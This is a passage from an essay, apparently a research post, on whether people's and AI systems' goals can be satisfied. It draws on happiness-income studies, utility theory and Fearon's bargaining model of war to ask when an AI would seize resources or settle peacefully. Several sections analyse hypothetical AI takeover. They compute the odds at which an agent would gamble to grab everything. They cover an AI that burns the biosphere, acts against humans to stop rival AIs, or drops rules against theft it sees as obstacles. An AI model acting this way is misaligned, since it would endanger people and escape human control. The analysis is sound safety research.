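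Daniel Kahneman, who had reported a plateau in 2010 with Angus Deaton, then worked with Killingsworth to find out why they disagreed. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the smartphone data and found that happiness plateaus only among the least happy 20% of people, at an income of about $100,000 according to Knowledge at Wharton. Among people in the middle of the happiness range, it keeps rising with log income, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000 than below. Perhaps money can ease the unhappiest people's troubles only up to a point.

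Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. Low earners rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups came close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. Satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of income can produce this pattern, so the larger gap doesn't show that money becomes more valuable as people get richer. If low earners make $20,000 and middle earners $75,000, middle earners make 3.75 times as much. For the next gap to be three times as large on a logarithmic scale, the wealthy would have to make 3.75³, or about 53, times as much as middle earners, which is roughly $4 million a year.

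The largest recent study, *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), covers 1.5 million people in 158 countries. It found that a doubling of income is associated with a rise of about 0.3 points on Gallup's ten-point ladder, after controlling for age, health, education and other factors. The figure is similar in poor and rich countries. Only 1% of the sample had an income above $75,000 after adjusting for household size, which suggests that any estimate of a satiation point near $95,000 is based on very few people.

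Correlations like these don't show that income is the cause. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same people over time in Britain, Australia and Germany, the effect of income was a quarter to a half as large as in a comparison of different people. But they note that a Swedish study of lottery winners, whose wealth changed by chance, found an effect similar to the worldwide one.

These studies measure how people feel or how they rate their lives, and a person can want more even if getting it doesn't make her happier. Still, most of them suggest that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income across the range of incomes people now have, though for an unhappy minority it rises more slowly over part of that range.

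### What the curve implies about a ceiling

A logarithm has no upper limit, so it matters whether the real curve is exactly logarithmic or only close to it. Economists describe the curvature by the elasticity of marginal utility, η. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η%. When η stays the same at every level of consumption, utility is

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η),

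where c is consumption as a multiple of its present level. For η = 1 the formula becomes u = ln c. If η is greater than 1, the term c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility never exceeds 1/(η − 1). If η is 1 or less, utility grows without limit.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) estimates 1.26 from six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) finds an average of 0.71 from 33 studies of how people change their hours of work when their pay changes. The table shows what these values imply if a person's consumption rises a thousandfold and then a thousandfold again.

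| η | Gain from the first thousandfold rise | Gain from the second | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 22 | 164 | none |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | none |
| 1.26 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. At 0.71, the second rise is worth more than seven times as much as the first, and at 1.26 it is worth about a sixth as much. A modest disagreement about people's current choices therefore leads to a very large one about what they would want from a galaxy.

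A ceiling can also be so far away that it makes little difference. With η = 2, a person gets 90% of the way there by consuming ten times as much as now. With η = 1.26 they would have to consume about 7,000 times as much, and with η = 1.1, ten billion times. With η = 0.9 there is no ceiling, and no survey could distinguish 1.1 from 0.9 well enough to tell whether one exists.

The formula also assumes that η never changes, which nobody has checked at incomes much higher than those of the very rich. Happiness surveys couldn't settle this even with richer respondents, because the answer scale has a maximum. The average person in a high-income country is at 6.7 on Gallup's ladder. At the slope Oparina and colleagues found for those countries, about twelve more doublings of income would bring her to 10, the top of the ladder, and the survey couldn't record any gain after that. The estimates therefore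 suggest that most people would still gain noticeably from the next few doublings, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the gains ever end.

### Standing relative to others

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. He thought that the richer countries could satisfy absolute needs within about a century, but that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

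In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of positional goods, which economic growth can't supply to everyone because they either are scarce by nature or lose value as more people get them. Examples are the only house on a quiet lake, the top job in a firm, and a degree that gets its holder an interview because few applicants have one.

Suppose two neighbours each care only about their share of their joint wealth:

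u₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and u₂ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

The two utilities always add up to 1, so both neighbours have a utility of 0.5 whether they hold 50 units each or 50,000. Thousandfold growth is therefore worth nothing to them, but seizing the other's half is worth as much as ever. For the two logarithmic actors in Drexler's example, the same growth was worth ten times as much as seizing the other's half.

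They can also gain by destroying what others have. If the first neighbour burns 25 of the other's 50 units, her utility rises from 0.5 to 50/75, or 0.67. She would have to double her own holding to gain as much by producing more. A linear agent has no such motive because it cares only about what it can use.

But a contest for standing doesn't need many resources. The neighbours would be just as well off with 5 units each, so if competing uses anything up, both gain by agreeing to compete less. They can also compete at different things. One can be the best baker in the village and the other the best chess player. A rich society has room for many contests, though each still has losers.

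How much people care about their relative position is uncertain. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, gave people at the Harvard School of Public Health a choice between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time.

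Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million choices from 3,358 people on an online work platform. Each choice was between small improvements, or small losses, in two of 126 aspects of life, such as the happiness of one's family or having one's traditions honoured. The researchers then estimated how much people valued one extra point of each aspect on a scale from 0 to 100. Children's health ranked highest, at 67 times the average, while signs of status ranked in the bottom tenth.

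People may not like to admit that they want to outdo their neighbours. Benjamin and colleagues tested for this bias and found that how socially desirable an aspect sounds explains about 15% of the variation in its estimated value. Much of the remaining variation could still reflect real differences in what people value, but the bias should be stronger for status than for most other aspects. Choices about one's own life also tend not to reveal when other goals are partly competitive. A parent who chooses a good education for her child may partly want the child to get ahead of other children.

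Comparison might also explain the well-being results. Andrew Jebb suggests in Medical Xpress' *Money only buys happiness* (2018) that people with high incomes compare themselves with others. *Income and Well-Being* reports that higher absolute and relative income both go with less negative emotion, but that only relative income goes with more positive emotion. If much of the benefit of income comes from earning more than others, raising everyone's income should do little for happiness, which is the pattern the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. In the rich countries, Oparina and colleagues found no statistically significant link between income growth and happiness growth from 2009 to 2019.

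That last result is weaker than it sounds. The data covered only 28 rich countries over 11 years. In the version with the fewest controls, the estimated effect of national income was about 1.2 points for each unit of log income, well above the estimate of 0.4 for individuals. But the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could have been zero. The data are compatible with growth doing people in rich countries no good or a great deal of good.

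### Power and security

Bostrom and colleagues think that most people's appetite for power also levels off quickly. Their example is that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so a strong preference for the certain one implies sharply diminishing returns.

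The example is persuasive about most people. But the gambler risks losing control of her own life, which would be terrible, to gain control of nine other people's, which many would hardly want. Her refusal shows how bad it is to have no power, but not how much she would value more power once she was safe. A cleaner test would guarantee her control of her own life and then offer either control of ten other lives for certain or a 10% chance of controlling a hundred. Some people would want neither, but politicians and founders, who are the people who compete for power, might find the choice difficult.

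Everybody can also have control over their own life at the same time. Wanting to control other people's lives too is positional, because there aren't enough lives to go around. If each of a hundred people wanted to run two lives, they would be a hundred short, and more planets wouldn't help unless they were populated with new people to be ruled.

Other evidence suggests that the modest form matters a great deal. Killingsworth asked people how much they felt in control of their lives, and their answers accounted for 74% of the association between income and momentary well-being. In choices collected by Benjamin and colleagues, financial security ranked among the most valued aspects of life, along with family well-being and health. These typically scored 5 to 20 times the average, while life satisfaction, which researchers often use as a summary of well-being, scored about twice the average.

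Security against illness or a bad harvest is satiable, because a person can store enough. How much a person needs for security against other people depends on what those people have. Suppose each of two countries feels safe only if its forces are at least k times as large as the other's. Both can feel safe if k is 1 or less, for example when defence is easy and half the rival's strength is enough. If k is 1.5, each needs 1.5 times the other's forces, which is impossible unless neither has any. Each will then keep arming, even though both may want only to live in peace.

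### Concern for others and for the world at large

Moral goals include both the least and the most resource-intensive things people want. Wanting nobody to go hungry is a satiable goal, because once the world's roughly eight billion people have enough to eat, more grain adds nothing. The clearest example of an insatiable moral goal is total utilitarianism, under which the value of a world is the total well-being of everyone in it, including people who don't exist yet.

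For a total utilitarian, as for a hedonistic one, value is roughly linear in resources, because a second galaxy of happy lives counts for as much as the first. It isn't exactly linear, because galaxies differ and a larger civilisation might save some resources by sharing its research. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or about 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Even on the lower figure, giving up a tenth of the stars is a large concession for a total utilitarian, because it means giving up 10³⁴ good lives.

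Most other moral views don't require anything on this scale. If one galaxy holds ten billion people, each with a well-being of 90, and we fill a second galaxy in the same way, total well-being doubles from 900 billion to 1.8 trillion. The average stays at 90, so this is no improvement according to average utilitarianism. According to person-affecting views, what matters is making people's lives go well, and nobody misses out if an extra happy person is never created. If all that matters is that everybody has enough, nothing more is needed once everybody does. Keeping promises and not killing require hardly any physical resources. Some philosophers think that each additional life adds less value than the one before. If the total value also has a ceiling, such a theory is satiable, though perhaps only at a very large population.

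A view that aims only to reduce suffering is harder to classify as satiable or insatiable. Someone who holds it has no use for resources once nobody suffers. But if others might use their resources to create minds that suffer, she may object strongly and want to control resources she has no wish to use, so wanting little for herself doesn't guarantee that she can live peacefully with them.

Few people seem to be committed total utilitarians. In the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), about three in ten professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Total utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, so it must have fewer supporters. People outside philosophy mix several principles. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants.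 People thought it good to create happy people and preferred worlds with higher total well-being, but they also preferred worlds with higher average well-being. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

Someone can think an extra happy life is good without valuing the trillionth nearly as much as the first. Ordinary concern often seems not to depend on quantity at all. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Perhaps people have a satiable wish to do something for birds, and about $80 satisfies it. Or perhaps they care about each bird but can't picture 200,000 of them, and would correct their answers on reflection. The results fit both explanations, which lead to opposite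 predictions about what people would do with a galaxy after long reflection.

Few people at present rank impartial aims near the top. In the choices that Benjamin and colleagues collected, helping others and global public goods both ranked in the bottom tenth, alongside status. The bias towards respectable answers should have raised these two aims, so their low rank is easier to believe than that of status. In the lottery study, people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use it on social problems. But Reynolds reports that most of them would have spent it on themselves, and that they cared no more about others' welfare than people who chose less.

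The more a person must give up to act on a value, the stronger that value has to be. Today, someone who thinks it would be slightly good to create happy lives elsewhere may have to choose between that and her children's education. If she had a thousand galaxies and all her personal wants were satisfied, she could create those lives without giving up anything she would notice. Present behaviour is therefore good evidence of how people rank impartial aims against urgent personal needs, but a poor guide to what they would do with a surplus.

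### From present wants to vast wealth

In 1930, Keynes expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four to eight times by 2030, and thought people would then choose to work about fifteen hours a week. Incomes have grown about as he forecast, but most full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. A Londoner of 1930 who described an ideal life would probably have asked for less than an ordinary Londoner has now, and few people today would be content with that life.

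People can't ask for things that nobody has invented. Some of the wants that grew after 1930 were for standing, but others were for antibiotics, air travel and central heating, which are absolute needs in Keynes's sense. Technologies that would come with vast wealth could change people's wants even more, and nobody who chose a $10 million lottery ticket was considering them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if people could live for an extremely long time, more of them might care about rewards in the distant future, because they could expect to receive them. A person who could run copies of herself might come to want as many as possible, which would make self-interest close to a linear goal.

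Some of the evidence suggests that people's wants are more limited. The richer Americans in Bain and Bongiorno's survey had fewer unfulfilled wants, and most people in the lottery study asked for far less than they could have. Personal comfort also has bodily limits. There is no obvious reason why a richer person should need a garden the size of a continent, since there are only so many hours in a day to enjoy it.

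The behavior of the very rich is the closest we have to direct evidence, but it doesn't settle the question either. Bostrom and colleagues report that the ten richest Americans were giving to philanthropy at an average rate of about 10% in the late 2010s. They could have given far more without changing how they lived, so they didn't keep the rest for comfort. Their reasons might include control of a company, rank, or plans to give later. People who have spent decades getting rich are also not a random sample of humanity, and whoever controls most of the resources in a much richer world may not be either.

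Humanity's total demand also depends mostly on its least satiable members, so we can't infer much about it from what the typical person wants. Suppose 100 people share 100 units of resources. If 80 of them want a tenth of a unit each and the other 20 want as much as they can get, the 80 need only 8 units in total and the 20 can use the remaining 92. The same arithmetic may apply to one person's wants if one of them is insatiable.

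## Can an agent with mostly satiable goals still want everything?

A person with a hundred modest wants and one unlimited want can use any amount of resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligent AI with present methods would kill everyone, apply this point to AI in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their example of a satiable preference is the desire for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she doesn't hoard oxygen canisters. If she also wants to make the world better, and keeps finding easy ways to do it, her preferences as a whole are insatiable.

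Suppose the utilities of the two wants add, so that u(r) = s(r) + t(r), where r is the amount the agent holds, s stops rising at some holding R, and t never stops rising. Beyond R, another unit adds nothing to s but something to t, so it increases u. This remains true if s combines a thousand strong wants and t is a single weak one.

An agent can combine its wants in ways other than addition. It might judge its situation by whichever of its two goals is doing worse, so that u = min(s, t). Once t has passed the highest value that s can reach, the agent gains nothing from raising t further. But the diver doesn't seem to work like this, since she still cares about the next improvement to the world even though she has only so much use for air.

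Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard or impossible to satisfy fully. If an AI had a hundred independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be about 99.4%. This calculation doesn't show how much the AI would do or risk to pursue that preference.

### How much is the rest worth to it?

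Consider an agent in a world of 100 units with the utility function

u(r) = 0.999·min(r/10, 1) + 0.001·(r/100).

The agent needs 10 units for its main goal, but it also weakly wants all 100, with each unit adding the same small amount of utility. Its utility is 0.9991 with 10 units and 1 with all 100. The other 90 units are worth 0.0009 to it, so it would take them if it could do so safely.

It would risk very little to get them, though. Suppose it could stake its 10 units on an attempt to seize everything, and would be left with nothing if it failed. The attempt is worth p, the chance of success, while keeping the 10 units is worth 0.9991, so the agent goes ahead only if the chance of failure is below 0.09%. If it already held all 100 units, it would even give away 90 of them to remove a 0.1% risk of losing everything. Forethought thinks this kind of reluctance is plausibly a large part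 of why people rarely try to take over the world.

If the linear term is instead 0.001·r and the stock is a million units, the agent's utility is 1.009 with 10 units and about 1,001 with the whole stock. An agent with 10 units will risk all of them for about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the whole stock.

These examples differ in both the value of each extra unit and the number of units available. The table separates these two factors and gives the lowest chance of success at which an agent with 10 units would gamble them for everything.

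| Value of each unit to the linear want | Stock of 100 | Stock of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.91% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.8% | 0.1% |

The cautious agent can become reckless just by learning that the world is larger, even though its preferences stay the same. It would accept a fair coin toss once the stock reached about 100,000 units, because the linear want could then add about as much utility as the main goal. Even the agent that accepts odds of one in a thousand gets 99% of its utility from its main goal when it holds 10 units. Anyone who watched it in a small world would probably conclude that it was easy to satisfy.

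The agent's choice therefore depends on how much utility the unsatiated want could add over the whole reachable stock, compared with what the agent would put at risk. A want without a ceiling can still add very little. If the faint want were logarithmic, 0.001·ln(1 + r), and the stock were 10²⁰ units, the agent would insist on a 96% chance of success. If it cared about its share of the stock instead of the amount, with a last term of 0.001·(r/stock), it would insist on at least 99.9%, however large the stock became. The danger comes from wants that are close to linear over an enormous range.

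The cautious agent still wants more than 10 units. It would try to take everything if its chance of losing were below 0.09%, and an agent much stronger than everyone else might face less risk than that.

Satisfying the main goal also has two opposite effects. An agent that holds nothing has nothing to lose, so it would gamble for everything at any odds, but an agent that has its 10 units is very careful. However, the agent values each of those units about 10,000 times as much as any later one, and once it has them it can put all its further effort into the faint want. Redwood Research counts this among the main drawbacks of satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences. People who don't have to struggle for food have more time to organise a rebellion, and the same could be true of an AI that wants to disempower its developers but is otherwise mostly easy to satisfy. Which effect is larger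 probably depends on whether fear of losing or lack of spare capacity was holding the AI back.

### Making sure, and keeping it safe

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can be insatiable even if none of its wants are. They imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and then on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

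An AI can gain only a limited amount of utility by using resources to become more certain that it has achieved its goal. Suppose every 10 units of resources halve the remaining chance that it has somehow failed. Its utility with r units is then 1 − 2^(−r/10), which is a CARA curve. With 100 units, the chance of failure is about one in a thousand, and more resources can add no more than that to its utility. An agent that is already 99.9% sure of its goal will therefore never accept more than a 0.1% risk to the goal in order to become surer.

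An agent with serious doubts is more dangerous. If it thinks its goal has only a 50% chance of being met, it would stake everything on a gamble with a 51% chance of making success nearly certain. Such doubts might persist, for instance if the AI suspects that it can't trust its own senses. But more resources don't always resolve them, because a thousand new cameras won't help if they all share the fault that worried it.

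Defence can give an agent a much stronger reason to take more resources. Suppose the agent with the faint linear want, in its world of 100 units, thinks there is a 2% chance that a hostile civilisation will eventually arrive and take everything. Its expected loss is about 0.02 of utility, over twenty times what it would gain from the other 90 units through its linear want. If holding those units would halve the danger, the agent would accept a 1.1% risk of losing everything to get them, compared with 0.09% without the threat. Its main goal is still satiable, but the agent needs far more resources to protect it than it needed to achieve it.

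How much defence is enough depends on the attacker, and nobody knows how strong aliens might be or whether there are any. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent that wants to protect something until the end of time has a reason to prepare for aliens that might arrive millions of years from now. This gives it a reason to build defences, but not always to fight its neighbours. A fleet that protected the car would also protect the people living near it, who might gladly help build the fleet. If the agent thinks those people are the threat, there is no such common interest.

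### Deadlines and narrow tasks

All three arguments assume that the agent cares about what happens everywhere and for as long as the universe lasts, but many goals are narrower. An agent that wants the car to be red until Friday doesn't care about aliens in a million years, and it has no use for a star that it can't reach by Friday. A deadline therefore shrinks the stock of resources the agent can reach. If the agent that accepted odds of one in a thousand could reach only 100 of its million units in time, it would insist on at least a 91.8% chance of success.

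A goal can also be narrow in scope. A chess program plays far better than any human, but it doesn't try to break into its opponent's computer, because it searches only legal moves. Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines, chooses from everything it could do in the world. The same goal of winning can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on the options the agent considers.

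In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that passivity conflicts with usefulness. They say that AI labs have already retrained systems that acted a bit lazy, and they expect tasks such as developing medical cures to require more and more initiative. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will keep the most capable systems as narrow as a chess program, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to have goals with no deadline. A medical researcher can show initiative and still care only about finishing this year's trial.

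They also observe that many people who seem lazy will grab lots of resources in a board game, and take this as a sign that such people lack opportunities rather than ambition. But the players also stop when the game ends, which is how an agent with a limited goal should behave.

### Laziness and hard-working servants

An agent may leave resources alone because getting them is too much trouble. Suppose that for the cautious agent, the effort of collecting the other 90 units counts as a loss of 0.01. The units are worth only 0.0009 to it, so it doesn't collect them. If better technology makes the work twenty times easier, the loss falls to 0.0005 and the agent collects them.

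Yudkowsky and Soares think that people often have large wants hidden by the effort it would take to fulfill them. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe asking people who claimed to have no vast ambitions whether they would consider having a friendly genie wipe out malaria if it explained every side effect. Anyone who says yes has a larger want than their daily life suggests. The want is still satiable, because it is fully met once malaria is gone.

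The stronger argument is that a lazy agent might create one that isn't lazy. Someone who faces an hour of chores every day for ten years has about 3,650 hours of work ahead of her. If she could build a tireless servant in a hundred hours, her laziness would be a reason to do it. *Can we just make it lazy?* extends this to a satisficing agent, which stops when the result is good enough, not because it hates work. Such an agent would have no objection to building a harder-working mind, or to removing its own laziness if that was easy enough.

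An agent with no objection to a plan may still have no reason to choose it, and many other plans may be good enough. The servant also needs some reason of its own to want the other 90 units. A person who builds a machine to do her laundry doesn't benefit if it wants to do all the laundry in the galaxy. But a lazy builder may not bother to prevent this, so the argument works best against agents that are careless as well as lazy.

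Yudkowsky and Soares regard the story of the lazy person and the argument from adding preferences as "valid simplifications" of something harder to convey. They think a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids pushing too hard and never builds anything that would push harder. They therefore expect training to produce only superficial laziness, which would disappear as an AI became more capable and began to modify itself. The arithmetic of adding utilities has no bearing on this prediction about how minds develop. They base the prediction on a recurring lesson of research on the problem but describe no particular experiments, so it is difficult to assess from their text.

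### Wanting more but refusing to take it

An agent can also want more resources but refuse to take them from others. For the cautious agent, a dislike of theft worth 0.001 is enough, because the other 90 units are worth only 0.0009. The reckless agent in its world of a million units would need a dislike worth about 1,000, or a rule against theft that it follows whatever the gain.

Such rules might fail because they have loopholes, or because the agent comes to see them as obstacles to what it really wants and removes them. People seem to see some of their rules as obstacles and others as part of what they want. Someone may resent having to ask for permission at work and drop the habit as soon as she can, but have no wish to become a person who is unkind to her partner. It is unclear which kind of rule a trained AI would have, and good behaviour in tests wouldn't settle it, since both kinds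 can produce the same behaviour while the rule is in force.

### Does consistent choice lead to hunger for resources?

A more theoretical argument suggests that goals with limits will be rare among competent agents. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, someone can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A competent agent avoids this, so it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. More resources help it do that, so it wants as many as it can get.

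The last step doesn't follow, because a utility function can be about anything, including the agent's own actions. A robot that always twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. A more useful example is a trading program that considers the trade a pure profit-seeker would make. If that trade is legal, its utility function gives 1 to making it. If the trade is illegal, the function gives 1 to making no trade. Everything else gets 0. The program's preferences are consistent, and it would gain nothing from a second planet. In practice, though, it is much easier to train a program for profit, because developers can see its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

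Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Whether pursuing them is rational also depends on the risks, what the agent would have to give up and what else it could do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

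Someone might answer that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the costs would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling its costs low already assumes something about its desires. This reply is fair for an agent that dislikes taking things, but less so for one that only dislikes spending time and energy, because a more capable agent needs less of both to do the same task.

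To see what instrumental reasoning alone implies, he represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world might turn out. He draws the numbers independently at random, with the same average for every world. The agent is therefore as likely to prefer either of any two options. If its only options are to seize the other 90 units or leave them alone, it has a 50% chance of preferring to seize them.

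With more than two options, an agent can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible outcomes usually has a middling value, whereas a predictable one is more often extremely good or bad, and so more often the best available. The effect can be mild. In his example with three options, their chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

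The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps them, but new desires would make it choose *a*. Changing its desires then gives it the value of one outcome, while keeping them gives it the better of two. If all three values are drawn at random from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

Finally, it favours options that leave it more choices later. If it can take one prize now or wait and pick from nine others, and all ten are equally likely to be the best, it waits nine times out of ten. This bias can favour gathering resources, which usually keep options open, but Gallow shows that the bias doesn't always do so. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, the bias makes it likely to play,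 which risks both its life and its property.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. This conclusion concerns how likely an agent is to have an insatiable want, not what happens if it has one. In his model, the agent is no more likely to prefer a world with a million paperclips to a world with ten than the reverse, because he draws a separate random value for each world. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that at least one of an AI's many preferences will always be for more of something. Gallow assumes random preferences only for the sake of argument, and he thinks we need empirical work to find out what future AI systems will want.

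### Harm from agents that can have enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would probably fare badly even if an AI had only satiable goals and nothing drove it to seek more certainty or stronger defences. Satiable goals may still take a great deal to satisfy. An AI satisfied with one galaxy could leave billions of others alone, but if it took the Milky Way, it might see people as competitors for the same matter and energy.

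Even if people don't want what the AI wants, they may be able to build something that does. Suppose there is a 1% chance they will create a rival superintelligence that takes everything. For an AI whose goals are otherwise fully met, the expected loss is 1% of everything it cares about. That gives it a far stronger motive to act against people than the cautious agent had to seize the other 90 units. It could stop people from building rivals without killing them, but that might be more trouble.

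The AI might also destroy people without seeing them as competitors or threats. It would start on Earth, and the simplest way to reach a few other solar systems may be to use up the nearest resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that burning the biosphere could give an AI a useful early boost. According to a figure given there from memory and not checked, a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An earlier start would let the AI reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. This is a strong motive for an insatiable agent, but an agent that needs only a few solar systems loses almost nothing by starting a little later.

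The satiable agent would therefore spare the Earth if it cared even slightly about doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might not care at all. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that an AI that cared slightly could easily care about the wrong thing. It might like having people around, for instance, but prefer an altered version of them.

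## When does an agent prefer a settlement to a fight for everything?

An AI that doesn't care about people may still make a deal with them if an attack would bring it heavy losses or might fail. Political scientists have long studied how states make the same choice. The only inputs to their standard model are the odds of winning, the losses each side would take in a fight, and the two sides' utility functions.

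### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war when both sides would do better to agree on the final result beforehand and avoid the costs of fighting. To explain a war, we need to know both why a state expected to gain from it and why it couldn't get something better by negotiating.

Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute 100 units of resources, and both have linear goals. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything otherwise, and the fight costs them c_A and c_B units. Fighting is worth 100p − c_A to A, so A prefers any larger share x to a fight. Fighting is worth 100(1 − p) − c_B to B, which keeps 100 − x under the agreement, so B prefers to settle as long as x is below 100p + c_B. Both therefore prefer a settlement if

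100p − c_A < x < 100p + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to a fight. If A and B are dividing 100 units, and each would use up 5 units by fighting, then at even odds the range gives A between 45 and 55 units. If A has a 90% chance of winning, it gives A between 85 and 95. Changing the odds moves the range, but its width is always the total that the two sides would use up by fighting.

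So linear goals alone don't make war rational. Even two paperclip agents with no values in common would both prefer a 50/50 split to an even fight that uses up some of their resources. But linear goals require each side to concede a lot for peace, because the other won't accept much less than it expects to win. The range of settlements both would accept can also be tiny compared with the stakes. If the agents were disputing a million units and a fight still used up 5 units from each of them, they would have to agree on a split that gave each between 499,995 and 500,005.

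The less two sides could win from each other, the less damage it takes to make settling better than fighting. The damage depends partly on how far the war would escalate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the model to AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that these AIs and people might lack the conventional stopping points, such as coastlines or the protection of civilians, that help human armies limit their wars. A war between them would then be worse once it began. But if both sides foresaw this, the higher expected losses would widen the bargaining range and give them more reason to settle first.

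The model assumes that the agents can divide what they are fighting over. Some stakes don't seem to be divisible, such as the Spanish throne, where a dispute over which prince should take it set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because the sides can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that even when the stakes are indivisible, there is a settlement both sides prefer to war. If they would have even odds in a war, for example, they could toss a coin for the throne and avoid the damage of fighting, provided that the loser accepts the result.

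### What each agent will accept

The smallest share an agent will accept depends on the shape of its goal. That share is the agent's certainty equivalent for the fight, which is the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble of fighting. For now, we assume that fighting has no costs, and that the winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing.

At even odds, the linear agent's certainty equivalent is 50 units. An agent with u = √r has a utility of 10 if it wins and 0 if it loses, which averages 5. Since √25 = 5, its certainty equivalent is 25 units. An agent that needs only 10 units, with u = min(r/10, 1), has an expected utility of 0.5, so its certainty equivalent is 5 units. The table gives certainty equivalents at other odds and adds a CARA agent with α = 0.05.

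| Chance of winning | Linear | Square root | CARA | Needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 13.7 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 44.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 81.9 | 9.9 |

Diminishing returns make an agent much more willing to settle when the outcome of a fight is in doubt, but they have much less effect when the agent is nearly sure to win. At 99% odds, the square-root agent will settle for no less than 98 units, only one fewer than the linear agent. The CARA agent's demand also rises steeply, because it will give up a 99% chance of near-complete success only for a holding that brings it almost as close to complete success. The agent that needs 10 units never demands more than 10.

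A weak party therefore benefits much more if its rival has a satiable goal than if it has one itself. Suppose a linear agent has a 99% chance of beating the agent that needs 10 units. It insists on at least 99 of the 100 units, so the satiable agent can get at most one, a tenth of what it needs. The satiable agent would accept that, since even 0.1 units are worth as much to it as a 1% chance of winning a fight. If the satiable agent has the 99% chance instead, it accepts 9.9 units, and the linear agent can keep up to 90.1.

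Fearon points out that two risk-averse sides have a bargaining range even if fighting would waste nothing, because the risk alone gives them a reason to settle. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, and each has an even chance of winning everything, both would accept any split from 25/75 to 75/25.

For most risk-averse agents, the smallest acceptable settlement also depends on what they already own. Suppose the square-root agent safely holds 100 units and can fight at even odds for another 100. Its expected utility from fighting is (√100 + √200)/2, or about 12.07, which is the utility of owning 145.7 units. So it now wants 45.7 units to stay out of the fight, up from 25. The CARA agent would still accept 13.7, because its minimum doesn't depend on what it owns. This is one reason Forethought recommends CARA utility for AI systems.

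### A 51% chance of $394

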